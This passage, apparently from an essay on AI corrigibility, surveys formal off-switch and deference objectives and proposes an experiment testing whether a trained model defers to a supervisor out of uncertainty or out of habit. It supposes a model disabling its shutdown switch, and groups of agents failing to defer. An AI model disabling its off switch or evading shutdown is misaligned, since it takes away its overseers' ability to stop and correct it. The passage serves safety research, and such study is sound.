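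Other researchers write deference into the objective. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes rewards that make an agent indifferent to shutdown, and agents that plan as if shutdown will never happen. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the objective into five parts: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. He weights them so that no gain on a later part can make up for a loss on an earlier one. A robot with this objective would defer even if the human erred half the time, so it would sometimes obey a young child. Nayebi calls his framework the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, but someone still has to build or train a system that measures the five parts correctly.

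Neither approach is enough when several machines interact. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows that machines which would each defer on their own can fail to defer as a group.

### Looking for this kind of deference in a trained system

The evidence for CHAI's claim consists mainly of proofs and small simulated games. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant, comes closest to a test with a larger trained system. Its response to players' corrections fits the theory, since it was uncertain about the goal and treated each removed block as evidence about it. But undoing a few blocks is a much weaker form of deference than accepting a shutdown, and the study did not establish that uncertainty caused the behavior. A chatbot stopping when told to would not establish this either, because its training may have rewarded stopping.

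An experiment would have to separate the two explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a language model on many tasks with hidden goals, where a simulated supervisor knows the goal and can stop the model. Asking should be worthwhile in only some of the tasks, so that the model can't do well by always asking. A second copy would earn a reward for waiting in every task. Researchers would then test both copies on new kinds of tasks with the values from the first example.

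| Change in the test | Copy that defers because it is uncertain | Copy with a habit of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor errs 5% of the time | Waits | Waits |
| The supervisor errs 20% of the time | Acts | Waits |
| A random process stops the model 20% of the time | Acts | Waits |
| The model knows the action is worth +10, and the supervisor errs 5% of the time | Acts | Waits |

The models would need to know or be able to estimate these error rates. If the first copy's behavior matched its column, its deference would depend on uncertainty as the theory predicts. Researchers could then test the safety claim by repeating the experiment with supervisors whose goals were unlike any in training, and by giving the model a way to disable the switch and investigate alone. A model that still let the supervisor stop it would be more robust than Carey's and Yudkowsky's arguments imply. If it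 disabled the switch, uncertainty would have produced deference only where the designers had already anticipated what people might want.
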